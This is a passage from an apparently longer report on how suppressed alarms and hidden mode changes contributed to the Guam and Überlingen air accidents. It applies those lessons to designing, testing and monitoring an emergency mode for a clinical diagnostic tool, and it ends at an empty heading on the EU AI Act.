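The radar software at Guam was supposed to alert air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low. According to *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, the warning originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. To get rid of false alarms, the FAA changed the software to give no warnings within 54 miles. This left a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

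The change took effect in February 1995. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that staff reportedly agreed on it as a temporary measure, but that no document of the agreement exists. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 noted the suppression as a point of information, which required no action. The evaluation also mentioned a notice to pilots, which nobody has been able to find. New software in April 1996 kept the same setting. A second evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention the suppression, which was still in place when the 747 crashed, two and a half years after it began.

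Investigators later ran a simulation with the original settings, which produced a visible and audible alert about 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The radar controller would have had to call the airport tower, and the tower controller would have had to call the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for this. That assumes the radar controller would have reacted promptly, although he had stopped watching the flight while still responsible for monitoring it. He didn't notice a cruder, purely visual warning that appeared on his other radar display six seconds before the crash and stayed there for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The suppressed system would also have made a sound, which he might have heard while looking elsewhere.

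The missing warning was only a contributing factor. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the captain failed to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members failed to monitor him effectively. It also cited the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. According to the findings, which the FAA reproduces, the first officer correctly called for abandoning the landing, but the captain didn't react properly.

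The people who approved the suppression knew about it, and the controllers at Guam may have known too, since the false alarms had annoyed them. But nothing reminded anyone whose job was to end the suppression that it was still in place. After the crash, the FAA restored the warning in only 17 days, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 false alarms a day. At that rate, the warning would have sounded falsely about 16,000 times while it was suppressed, which helps explain why nobody hurried to restore it.

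The FAA then checked the warning at all 193 sites that had it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, the settings didn't match a newly installed radar. Test flights at 23 sites revealed an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning had been suppressed without anyone knowing.

Even then, the tower at Guam had a similar problem. In September 1999, an FAA representative said that the tower was now receiving audible low-altitude warnings, but two weeks later it turned out that it wasn't. The equipment was in place, but the radar facility never transferred the flight data needed to trigger the tower's alarm. Nobody working in the tower could have discovered this from the silence, because a working alarm is also silent when no aircraft is flying too low.

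### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. These details come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air-accident investigation agency.

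Technicians in Zurich had begun to rearrange the airspace sectors. About 20 minutes before the collision, they switched the controller's workstation to fallback mode. In this mode, it no longer matched aircraft on the radar picture to their flight plans automatically. It also no longer showed the visual conflict alert, which normally appears two minutes before two aircraft come too close to each other.

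The controller knew he was in fallback mode and remembered that it required him to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, but he didn't know that the visual alert was unavailable. The workstation marked unavailable modes in red but didn't show which protections were missing from the mode he was using.

Other ways of informing him also failed. A memorandum announced that controllers would have to work in fallback mode but did not list what they would lose. Neither of the two controllers on the night shift had read the instructions for the work. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms, and the system manager's briefing left out the effects on the radar. Most of the Zurich controllers whom BFU interviewed didn't fully know what fallback mode removed.

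The visual alert would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. Without it, he noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began that instruction, the collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed.

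There was also an acoustic alert. The main radar computer, still running in the background, sent it over a direct line to a separate loudspeaker 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. Later checks found no malfunction. The alert sounded only once and didn't require anyone to acknowledge it. The BFU thought hearing it would probably have made little difference by then, because the controller had already acted and believed he had resolved the conflict.

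An indicator on the workstation would have addressed only one of many problems. The BFU found two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the device's advice. The underlying causes it found were contradictory international rules on how to use such devices and a management that had for years tolerated a single controller working at night. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on another radio frequency. The main telephone lines were down, and controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the conflict, tried eleven times to warn Zurich.

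Still, a clear message could have helped. BFU suggests that a controller who knows the visual alert is missing may plan more cautiously. The controller's colleague left to rest at about 21:15, two minutes after the changeover to fallback mode began. If the screen had listed the lost protections then, they might have decided that both should stay.

People need to know when a function returns as well as when it stops working. The telephones came back 55 seconds before the collision, and the first call arrived seven seconds later, but nobody answered it. BFU considers it very probable that the controller ignored the ringing because nobody had reported the telephones as working again.

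BFU recommended that the workstation indicate when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable. It also recommended that the acoustic alert be loud enough not to miss and continue until the controller acknowledges it. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, put more weight on preparation and criticised BFU for saying little about how to assess the risks before such work begins. The display also depends on this preparation, because a screen can list the missing protections only if somebody has worked out beforehand what they are.

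### Why silence is ambiguous

If no warning appears, there may be no danger, or the warning function may not be working. Suppose an allergy check is off for 500 of every 10,000 drug orders, and 2% of orders are dangerous whether it is on or off. When on, the check catches 90% of dangerous orders and never raises a false alarm. Then 10 of the 500 unchecked orders are dangerous (2%), compared with 19 of the 9,329 checked orders that produce no warning (about 0.2%).

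| | Check on | Check off |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 9,500 | 500 |
| Dangerous orders | 190 | 10 |
| Dangerous orders caught | 171 | 0 |
| Orders that go through without a warning | 9,329 | 500 |
| Dangerous orders among these | 19 | 10 |
| Chance that an order without a warning is dangerous | 1 in 491 | 1 in 50 |

An order without a warning is about ten times as likely to be dangerous when the check is off. The check is off for only 5% of orders, but these account for about a third of the dangerous orders that go through. The clinician sees the same screen whether the check is on or off, so even if she understands the check perfectly, she can't tell which risk applies.

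The calculation also assumes that she is equally careful in both cases. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students did worse with a warning system that had silently failed than with none, so the real difference may be larger.

The absence of a protection therefore needs its own signal, shown where people make the decision that the protection normally guards. The memorandum in Zurich and the evaluation report on Guam both contained relevant information, but neither was on a controller's screen. For the allergy check, the signal belongs on the order form, next to the submit button.

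Cockpit instruments already show pilots when a reading is unreliable. The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and a needle in the cockpit shows whether the aircraft is above or below it. If the signal is lost, an "off" flag covers the needle. Pilots can't easily read the needle without seeing the flag, and they don't have to remember a notice from before the flight.

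A well-placed warning can still be misunderstood. At Guam, the glideslope transmitter had been out of service for a month, and the captain had mentioned this in his briefing. According to the NTSB, the "off" flags should have been covering his needles. Yet during the approach the flight engineer asked whether the glideslope was working, the captain said it was, and the first officer said it wasn't usable. The captain asked about it again 40 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the crew had enough information to ignore the glideslope, but the uncertainty still took up the captain's attention when he should have been checking his altitude.

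### What makes people notice a status signal

Pilots have to read the autopilot's mode from small labels, much as a clinician would have to read the tool's mode from a label. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers artificially changed mode labels during the flight to see whether the pilots noticed. They also simulated a failure of the glideslope indication by making it disappear.

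The pilots watched basic readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. In other cases they looked at a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. A label can therefore fail even if eye-tracking shows that people look at it.

Pilots can also miss the effects of a wrong mode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches with the autopilot set to a flight path angle. On one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical-speed mode instead, the mix-up many people suspect in the Air Inter accident. The aircraft began to descend much too fast, and 10 of the 12 pilots didn't detect this until it was well off its path. The sample is small, but these pilots had minutes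 to watch the approach, with displays both at eye level and on the instrument panel. A clinician who glances at a diagnosis for a few seconds has much less chance of noticing something odd.

An indicator's position and contrast affect whether people notice it. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a computer model of attention against pooled results from studies of pilots who missed unexpected events that mattered for safety. They attribute many accidents partly to people's failure to notice events that are inconspicuous, unexpected and outside the centre of their vision. A small grey label in the corner of the clinician's screen would be all three.

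Attention researchers often use the SEEV model, named for four influences on where people look: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Emergency modes are rare, so clinicians don't expect one to be on and are less likely to look at its status label. Designers can compensate by making the label stand out and putting it where clinicians are already looking, so that reading it takes no extra effort. Training can raise the label's value by teaching clinicians what it means for their next order.

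Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as making sense of a situation rather than just scanning instruments. This fits what happened in Zurich, where the controller saw the mode but didn't know its consequences. A label that reads "Emergency mode" would create the same problem. "No specialist has reviewed this diagnosis" states the consequence, so the clinician doesn't have to remember it from training.

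Sound reaches people who are looking at the patient, but it is brief, and busy people may not hear it, as in Zurich. Spencer (2000), in *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, a thesis by a US Air Force pilot, cites a NASA review of 500 incident reports. In computerised cockpits, air traffic controllers detected half of the altitude errors, and the altitude alarm prompted only 10% of the crews' own recoveries. These figures probably understate the alarm's usefulness, because an error that an alarm prevents is less likely to be reported. Spencer proposes alerts that identify the problem and offer guidance as well as attracting attention. For a ward, that suggests a short tone followed by text that stays on the screen.

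A second person isn't a reliable substitute for a good signal. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found that when the pilot flying looked less at the main flight instrument and more at the navigation instrument, the pilot assigned to monitor did the same. If a doctor and a nurse are both watching the patient's heart rhythm, they may miss the same label. The on-call pharmacist, who has a different task and sees the case on another screen, is more likely to notice it.

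Noticing the label is also only the first step. In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 airline accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either the hazard had no alert or the alert didn't help the crew enough. He sorted the failures by stage: detecting the alert, understanding it, choosing an action, giving it priority and carrying it out. His review covers only accidents, so it can't show how often alerts succeed, but it suggests that designers should write the label with the clinician's next action in mind. For example, "Allergy warnings won't stop this order: read them" is more useful than "Blocking disabled".

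### Distraction and habituation

The surest way to get a clinician's attention is to cover the screen with a notice until she presses a button. But dismissing the notice takes time and can become a habit. We can estimate the trade-off from the earlier figures, in which clinicians who don't know the emergency mode is on miss 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 cases than those who do.

Suppose 60% of clinicians take in a small label and 95% take in a full-screen notice, which needs five seconds to read. Over 1,000 consultations in emergency mode, the label leaves 400 clinicians unaware of the mode, and they miss 20 additional wrong answers. The notice leaves 50 unaware, and they miss 2.5. The notice therefore prevents 17.5 missed errors and adds 83 minutes of reading. It is worthwhile unless a five-second delay does more than 1.75% as much harm as acting on a wrong answer. The delay might do that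 much harm during chest compressions, but it probably doesn't when a nurse opens the record ten minutes later.

If the notice becomes so familiar that only 70% of clinicians read it before dismissing it, it prevents 5 missed errors instead of 17.5. Something similar may have happened to the exception menu in Norwegian hospitals.

Repetition seems the most likely cause of such habits, so the notice should appear as rarely as possible. The person who started the mode doesn't need it. In the earlier example, two other people consult the diagnosis in each of 100 emergencies. If the notice appears once for each of them, staff see it 200 times. If it appears on every screen and each person opens ten, they see it 2,000 times and learn nothing new from 1,800 of those.

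A periodic reminder sound also mostly reaches the team at the bedside, who already know the mode is on, and it competes with alarms about the patient. BFU recommended that an alert continue until somebody acknowledges it, which makes sense for two aircraft on a collision course because the controller has to act at once. A change in the tool's mode rarely requires immediate action, so a continuous sound would disturb the team more than it would protect the patient. A vibrating badge might be a good compromise for reminders, since it disturbs only the person wearing it.

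The status signal also becomes less effective if the mode is on too often. If a third of the records on a ward show an emergency banner, the banner becomes part of the screen's normal appearance, whatever its colour or brightness.

False alarms can lead people to ignore a warning or, worse, to remove it, as staff did at Guam. A status display that repeatedly shows protections as missing when everything is working would invite the same response.

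### Rules for silenced alarms

Medicine, aviation and the process industries all have rules for showing that somebody has silenced an alarm. Standards bodies and regulators revise these rules, so a designer should check which version applies.

IEC 60601-1-8 (second amendment, 2020), the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, distinguishes between silencing only the sound and switching off all the alarm signals. It also distinguishes between a pause that ends by itself and a state that lasts until somebody changes it. The equipment must show which of these states it is in. Manufacturers may add a reminder signal that repeats while the alarm is off.

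The US rule on flight-crew alerts in airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires warnings and cautions to get attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The crew must be able to suppress a disruptive false alert caused by a failure of the alerting function, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they could use it by accident or reflex. The cockpit must then show unmistakably that the alert is suppressed. The rule also limits the use of red and amber for purposes other than alerting, so that these colours keep their meaning.

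ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarms in process plants, lets operators "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, after which the system restores it. The 2016 edition distinguishes shelved alarms from those that the plant's design suppresses automatically and those that staff have taken out of service for maintenance. Operators can list the alarms in each state.

All three require the suppression to be visible, but they suit different workplaces. A list works well for a plant operator who sits at one console for a whole shift. Clinicians move between patients and may never open a list, so they need the information on the patient's record. A list is still useful to a supervisor. If someone at the FAA had been responsible for a list of suppressed warnings with their start dates, that person would have had more reason each month to question the entry for Guam.

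In an emergency mode, the system has to mark each answer as well as follow these rules, because the mode changes how much people should trust each answer, whereas a silenced alarm affects what they hear about one hazard.

### The display for the thousand collapses

The tool's display must show the settings specified earlier, including the lower threshold, the postponed specialist review and the allergy warnings that no longer block orders. The wording below is for a mode that Dr Lind starts at 14:02.

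| Situation | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Banner above the answers | "Emergency mode 14:02 to 14:22, started by Dr Lind. No specialist has reviewed new diagnoses. Allergy and interaction warnings do not block orders." |
| Answer with confidence of 0.9 or more | "Not reviewed" |
| Answer between 0.7 and 0.9 | "Not reviewed. Right in about 8 of 10 similar cases." |
| Answer between 0.5 and 0.7 | "Not reviewed. Right in about 6 of 10 similar cases." |
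| No answer | "Emergency mode: no cause reached 50%." |
| Order form | "Warnings will not stop this order," next to the submit button |
| First view by anyone else | The banner text fills the answer panel until the person presses once. |
| Two minutes before the end | A short tone, and "Normal mode returns at 14:22. Renew?" |
| After the end | "Normal mode since 14:22. All checks on for new answers. 2 earlier answers not yet reviewed." |

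In emergency mode, the tool shows answers in 850 of 1,000 cases. No specialist has reviewed any of them, and 350 are weaker than usual, with a confidence below 0.9. The answers need one kind of mark for missing review and another for low confidence, because a single warning on all 850 would hide which ones are weaker. The low-confidence mark should differ in shape as well as colour, for example with a dashed outline, since some people can't distinguish the colours.

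The marks have to stay with an answer when somebody copies it into the notes, prints it or sends it to another ward. Otherwise, "Possible pulmonary embolism, not reviewed" could arrive in intensive care as "pulmonary embolism". The nurse also has to pass the warning on in a spoken handover. A handover form can include the sentence "This diagnosis came from emergency mode and still needs a specialist's review", so that the nurse doesn't have to remember to add it.

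The banner shows clock times instead of a countdown. Someone who arrives at 14:15 can see that the mode has been on for 13 minutes and judge which orders it may have affected. A countdown would show only the time left and would keep moving at the edge of everyone's vision. The banner also includes Dr Lind's name so that the newcomer knows whom to ask about the emergency, and pressing the name could call her.

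The sentence on the order form describes what will happen to the order. A message with only the words "Emergency mode" would leave out the danger, as the red-box warning did in the vecuronium case. Amber seems a better colour for the banner than red, because staff should be able to associate red with immediate danger to the patient.

The notice for people who open the record later is the most intrusive part of the design. It should cover only the tool's answers, not the patient's pulse, oxygen level or drug chart. One press removes it, and the log records who pressed and when. The log entry proves only that the notice was on the screen, because people can dismiss it without reading it.

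The final message applies a lesson from the telephone problems in Zurich. Without this message, a clinician may keep double-checking everything after the protections have returned, or may assume that the specialist has reviewed the earlier answers. The on-call specialist and pharmacist should receive the same information, along with a list of every patient whose record is in emergency mode or has unreviewed answers.

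### When the indicator fails

If a banner appears only in emergency mode, its absence can mean either that the mode is off or that the banner has failed. The remedy is to show a message in normal mode too, such as a small line reading "Normal mode: all checks on". If neither message appears, the status is unknown.

But people are unlikely to notice that. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator took several minutes to notice that symbols had vanished from a display directly in front of them, and a line of text that is always there would probably be even easier to overlook. So a failure has to add something to the screen. If the answer panel receives no status update for, say, ten seconds, it should replace the line with "Mode unknown: checks may be off" and put the same words on every new answer.

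An indicator can also fail by showing that a system is working when it isn't. The day before the Korean Air crash at Guam, the crew of a Boeing 727 on a test flight there saw the glideslope needle centred, with no "off" flag, although the transmitter was out of service. They ignored the reading because they knew about the outage. The NTSB found that the installation of a new navigation system had probably disturbed that aircraft's displays. In later ground tests, stray radio signals also moved a needle, and a steady signal could make the flag retract. The test signals were very strong and close to the antenna, so the NTSB thought it unlikely that such signals had misled the Korean Air crew for long.

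The equivalent fault in the diagnostic tool is a line that reads "All checks on" when the allergy database has stopped responding, which can happen if the line only repeats the mode setting. The FAA made a similar mistake about the Guam tower when it treated installed equipment as evidence that the alarms were reaching the controllers. A safer message is based on what the checks have done. When the allergy check finishes, it attaches a record to the order, and the form shows "Allergy check completed 14:05" only if that record exists. Otherwise, the form shows "Allergy check not completed", whether the cause is the emergency mode, a broken server or a mistake in the settings.

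The banner should also be part of the answer panel, not a separate window, so that nothing can cover it and leave the answers visible. If the panel can't draw the banner, it shouldn't show unmarked answers. It could show them as plain text with "Mode unknown" in front of each, because withholding answers in an emergency could do more harm than showing them with a warning.

This last safeguard works only if the link that carries the status is reliable. Suppose 1 in 100 records is in emergency mode when somebody opens it, and the link independently fails 1 time in 100. When "Mode unknown" appears, the record is in normal mode 99 times out of 100, and staff will soon learn to disregard the message. If the link fails only once in 10,000 openings, staff will rarely see the message and will have more reason to take it seriously. The message should also include a check that staff can do without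 the tool, such as asking the patient or a relative about allergies before giving the drug.

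## Testing the mode and judging whether it is fit for use

Many of the figures behind the design so far are invented, such as the 60% of clinicians who take in a small mode label. A hospital has to replace them with measurements before it relies on the mode. The safest order is to replay past emergencies on a computer, analyse the hazards, run timed simulations with intended users, and only then use the mode on patients and keep monitoring it. If a stage reveals a problem, the designers can revise the mode before the next stage, which carries more risk.

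### Replaying past emergencies

The hospital runs the tool on records of real collapses, once in normal mode and once in emergency mode, using only the information available at the time. Reviewers who haven't seen the tool's answers decide what the right diagnosis was. The test shouldn't include records the designers used to choose the threshold, because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it.

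The hospital should measure coverage and error rate separately for each mode, and also measure the error rate among the answers that only emergency mode shows. Suppose staff use the tool 9,000 times in normal mode and 1,000 times in emergency mode, and it performs as it did in the 1,000 collapses. It gives 5,350 answers, of which 350 are wrong. The combined error rate is 6.5%, but the rate is 14.7% in emergency mode and 29% among the answers that only emergency mode shows. The hospital should also rerun the tool on the records with only the wider search and then with only the lower threshold, to see which change produces the benefit.

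Few hospitals have 1,000 collapses on record. The next table shows the results for 200 collapses if the tool performed exactly as in the example. The 95% limits give the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 100 | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 11% to 35% |
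| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |

If giving no answer is half as bad as giving a wrong one, an answer is worth showing when its chance of being wrong is below 50%. The first two bands pass easily. The third may not, and the hospital would need about 650 collapses to be reasonably sure that it passes. It could pool records with other hospitals, or start with a threshold of 0.7 and log the weaker answers without showing them. In the earlier cost table, a threshold of 0.7 saves 600 of the 750 points that a threshold of 0.5 would save, so the hospital loses little by waiting for more data.

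### One unsafe action, step by step

Replaying records shows how often the tool is wrong, but not how a clinician might misuse a correct or clearly labelled answer. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that its model of how accidents happen covers more than failed components. That suits an emergency mode, which can harm a patient even when every part works as designed.

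An STPA analyst describes a system as a set of controllers, human or software, that act on something and receive feedback about it. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to mode confusion in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as their example. They attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take the wrong action. The analyst therefore has to spell out each controller's process model, find out how it could become inaccurate, and write requirements that prevent this.

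In the collapse, the loss to prevent is death or serious harm from wrong or missing treatment. The clinician controls the treatment, and the tool's panel gives her feedback. Her process model includes the active mode, the threshold and whether a specialist has reviewed the diagnosis. Thomas (2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the action "treat the patient for the diagnosis on the screen".

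| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Necessary but not taken | She doesn't treat an embolism because she thinks a blank panel rules it out. |
| Taken when it is unsafe | She gives a clot-dissolving drug on a 62% lead, believing that the normal threshold of 0.9 applies. |
| Taken too early or too late | She gives the drug just before an ultrasound that would have ruled out an embolism. |
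| Stopped too soon or continued too long | She continues the drug after the specialist has rejected the diagnosis. |

For the second row, mode confusion, the analyst asks how a competent clinician could come to believe that the normal threshold applies, and turns each explanation into a requirement and a test.

| Why she believes it | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague started the mode before she arrived. | Everyone who opens the record sees a notice once. | Bring a newcomer into a simulated emergency. |
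| Someone copied the diagnosis into the notes without its mark. | The mark stays with the answer. | Copy, print and export an answer by every available route. |
| She thinks the mode has expired, but someone else renewed it. | A renewal changes the end time on every open screen. | Renew the mode from a second terminal. |
| The panel still shows the normal-mode line because the status update is late. | No answer appears without the mode that produced it. | Delay the status link and watch what the panel shows. |

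The last row shows a flaw in the display described earlier. During the ten seconds before the panel shows "Mode unknown", it could show a 62% answer under the line "Normal mode: all checks on". The tool should send the mode and the answer as a single message, so that the panel can't show one without the other.

The analyst should also consider a clinician who knowingly skips the ultrasound because she thinks there is no time. An ultrasound machine closer to the bed might help her, but a better label wouldn't.

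STPA does not estimate how often each scenario will happen, and it produces no requirement for a scenario that nobody thinks of, so nurses, pharmacists and night staff should take part in the analysis. Basnight's *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* also applies the method to mode confusion. This shows that the analysis is possible, but not that it makes accidents rarer.

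### What a program can check

A program called a model checker can do part of the search, as it did in Bredereke and Lankenau's wheelchair test. For the emergency mode, it would compare a model of the tool with a model of what the user expects. If eight events can happen, such as opening the record or renewing the mode, there are 262,144 possible sequences of six events, too many to try by hand.

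In a study of conflicts between flight crews and autopilots, Pizziol notes that researchers can model an autopilot this way because its behaviour is known, discrete and deterministic. The part of the tool that switches modes has the same properties, so the team can check it without modelling how the tool reaches a diagnosis.

Bredereke and Lankenau describe a well-known case that several research groups have used to try out such programs. The captain of an MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but the aircraft climbed dangerously higher. An adjustment to the vertical speed had cancelled the instruction without the captain's knowledge. A model checker can find this fault because the user's model still includes levelling off after the adjustment, while the machine's doesn't.

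The emergency mode could have a similar fault. Suppose two terminals show "Renew?" at 14:20. Dr Lind ends the mode on one, and ten seconds later a nurse presses "Renew" on the other. If the software treats this as a new start, the mode is on again while Dr Lind believes it is off. A model checker would find this sequence even if nobody had thought of it, provided the model includes two terminals.

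The check depends on how accurately the model describes the user's beliefs about the system. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that finding out what a person believes is difficult and expensive, and that these beliefs change as the person learns and forgets. A model based on training material describes an idealised user. Bredereke and Lankenau still think an imperfect model is useful, because a confusion it exposes could well happen to real people. They also quote the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could match them. For such designs, the details of one person's beliefs matter less.

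Hourizi and Johnson objected that mode errors have a deeper cause, which is that people tend to notice the signs that confirm the mode they expect. A model that assumes the user notices every label can't capture this tendency. Running the program also can't show whether a clinician will see the banner during chest compressions, whether 0.5 is a good threshold, or whether the installed software behaves like the model.

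### A simulation with a hidden mode change

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, which used timed cases and three levels of support, is a good starting point for testing the emergency mode. Before building their displays, the researchers surveyed 19 physicians about what information would help and interviewed nine. A test of the emergency mode could recruit 60 clinicians who would use the tool in their work, including night staff and new arrivals. Each would work through 18 timed cases: six without the tool, six in normal mode and six in emergency mode.

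Every case should appear equally often in each condition, and the order of the conditions should vary between clinicians, so that differences in case difficulty or improvement with practice don't favour one condition. The tool should show the same answers it gave when the hospital replayed the records. Six cases in emergency mode would then produce three strong answers, two weak ones and one blank panel. The clinicians should also have a second task, such as a phone call or another patient, because a real emergency would divide their attention.

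The researchers record whether the treatment was right, how long the first useful action took and what the clinician did after seeing a wrong answer. They can then estimate r, w and h, the probabilities that determine how far the hospital should lower the threshold for its own staff. They also need the comparison with no support, because emergency mode could do better than normal mode and still be worse than having no tool.

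With 60 clinicians, each condition produces 360 decisions. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70% if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because the same clinicians and cases recur, so a small pilot should come first.

Even then, the test will give only a rough estimate of how often clinicians follow wrong answers that normal mode would have hidden. Only about 36 of the 360 decisions in emergency mode would involve such an answer. If clinicians follow 18 of them, the true share could lie anywhere between 34% and 66%. Recruiting more clinicians is a better way to narrow this range than adding more wrong answers, which would make the tool seem less reliable than it is and might change how participants treat its advice.

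In a nineteenth case, the mode changes as if a colleague at another terminal had started or ended emergency mode. The tool shows all the usual signals, but the researchers don't mention the change. For half of the clinicians, the tool goes from normal to emergency mode and then shows a plausible but wrong diagnosis with 62% confidence. For the other half, it goes from emergency to normal mode and shows a blank panel, although it has a correct lead with 62% confidence.

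The researchers record whether each clinician notices the change, how many seconds she takes to notice it, and what she does before then. Mentioning the change to a colleague or pressing the banner would count as noticing. When the case ends, the screen goes dark and the researchers ask which mode the tool was in and which checks were off. Each clinician can take this part of the test only once, because the questions alert her to watch for mode changes.

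The reported results have to include the people who never noticed the signal. If 45 clinicians notice it after an average of 12 seconds and 15 never do, reporting only the average would make a poor signal look good. The share of all 60 clinicians who had noticed after 10, 30 and 120 seconds is more informative.

### What 60 trials can show

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all 60 clinicians notice the change is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. A perfect result is thus still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. If 6 of the 60 fail to notice, the observed rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 20%.

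The limits are wider for each direction of the mode change because only 30 clinicians experience each one. Even with no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

Requiring a perfect result would also often lead the hospital to reject a good design. A mode with a true failure rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 trials. To support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, the hospital needs either 59 trials with no failures or 93 with at most one. It should choose between these before the test starts, because adding 34 trials only after seeing a failure gives a bad design a second chance to pass.

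A simulation also can't reproduce how months of use change people's habits. Participants know someone is watching, and they see the banner a few times in an hour instead of a few times a year.

### Watching the mode in service

The hospital should decide in advance which results will lead to a change, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. The limits below are starting points for the invented tool.

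| Measure | Sign that something has to change | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Starts that were real emergencies | Fewer than 30 of the last 50 | Ask why staff start the mode, and repair normal mode if it obstructs them. |
| Emergencies in which nobody started the mode | More than 1 in 5 | Make the button or the automatic suggestion easier to use. |
| Time left on after the emergency | More than 10 minutes in half of the uses | Shorten the limit, or prompt the team to end the mode. |
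| Answers between 0.5 and 0.7 | 13 or more wrong among the last 20 | Raise the threshold to 0.7 while reviewers look for the cause. |
| Staff who name the wrong mode when asked the same day | More than 2 of the last 20 | Redesign the signal and repeat the hidden mode change. |
| Near misses, such as a wrong drug that someone stops in time | Two with the same cause, or one that could have killed | Correct the cause, and suspend that part of the mode if necessary. |
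| "Mode unknown" messages | More than 1 in 1,000 openings of a record | Repair the status link. |

The first limit comes from the break-even point of 46% calculated earlier. A count of 30 in 50 is 60%, but its 95% confidence interval extends down to 46%. The limit for weak answers allows for chance variation. If 40% of them are wrong in the long run, a set of 20 will contain 13 or more errors only about 2% of the time. Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so the first response is temporary.

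Judging whether the weak answers are right is harder than counting them, because a doctor who has read "Possible pulmonary embolism" may write that diagnosis in the notes without firm evidence, and the tool will then appear to have been right. Reviewers should rely on scans, later tests and post-mortem findings, and shouldn't see the tool's answer until they have made their own judgement.

The number of near misses reported depends on how willing staff are to report them. A rise can mean that the mode has become more dangerous or that staff have started to trust the reporting system. If staff use the mode every week and report nothing for six months, someone should ask them why.

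None of these measures shows whether patients do better with the mode than without it. Finding that out would take a randomised comparison, like the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. A hospital group could introduce the mode on its wards in random order and compare the wards that have it with the wards still waiting for it.

Each new version of the diagnostic software needs another replay of past emergencies, since a score of 0.62 may no longer mean the same thing. The log should record which version produced each answer, or reviewers will mix results from different versions.

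### US guidance on time-critical software

The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which software the agency intends to regulate as a medical device. The FDA is concerned that automation bias increases in urgent decisions, when people have too little time to consider other information.

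The agency's examples of devices include software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single suitable treatment pathway for chronic low back pain, if doctors can review the basis of the advice. It still oversees the same software if the software handles acute back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment.

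Officials explained the limits of this rule at an online meeting for industry, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software isn't a device merely because it is used in acute care, and predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't always make it one. These limits probably won't exempt an emergency mode, because the clinician has no time to review its advice.

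The normal mode of the same tool might still be unregulated, because under the FDA's guidance one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. A developer who adds an emergency mode to an unregulated tool may therefore turn part of it into a medical device. If the tool analyses scans or raw heart tracings, it is a device in both modes.

The guidance explains which software is a device, but not which other requirements a device must meet. It mentions that developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review a recommendation for themselves. When someone asked at the meeting what evidence would be suitable, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations.

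### The EU AI Act

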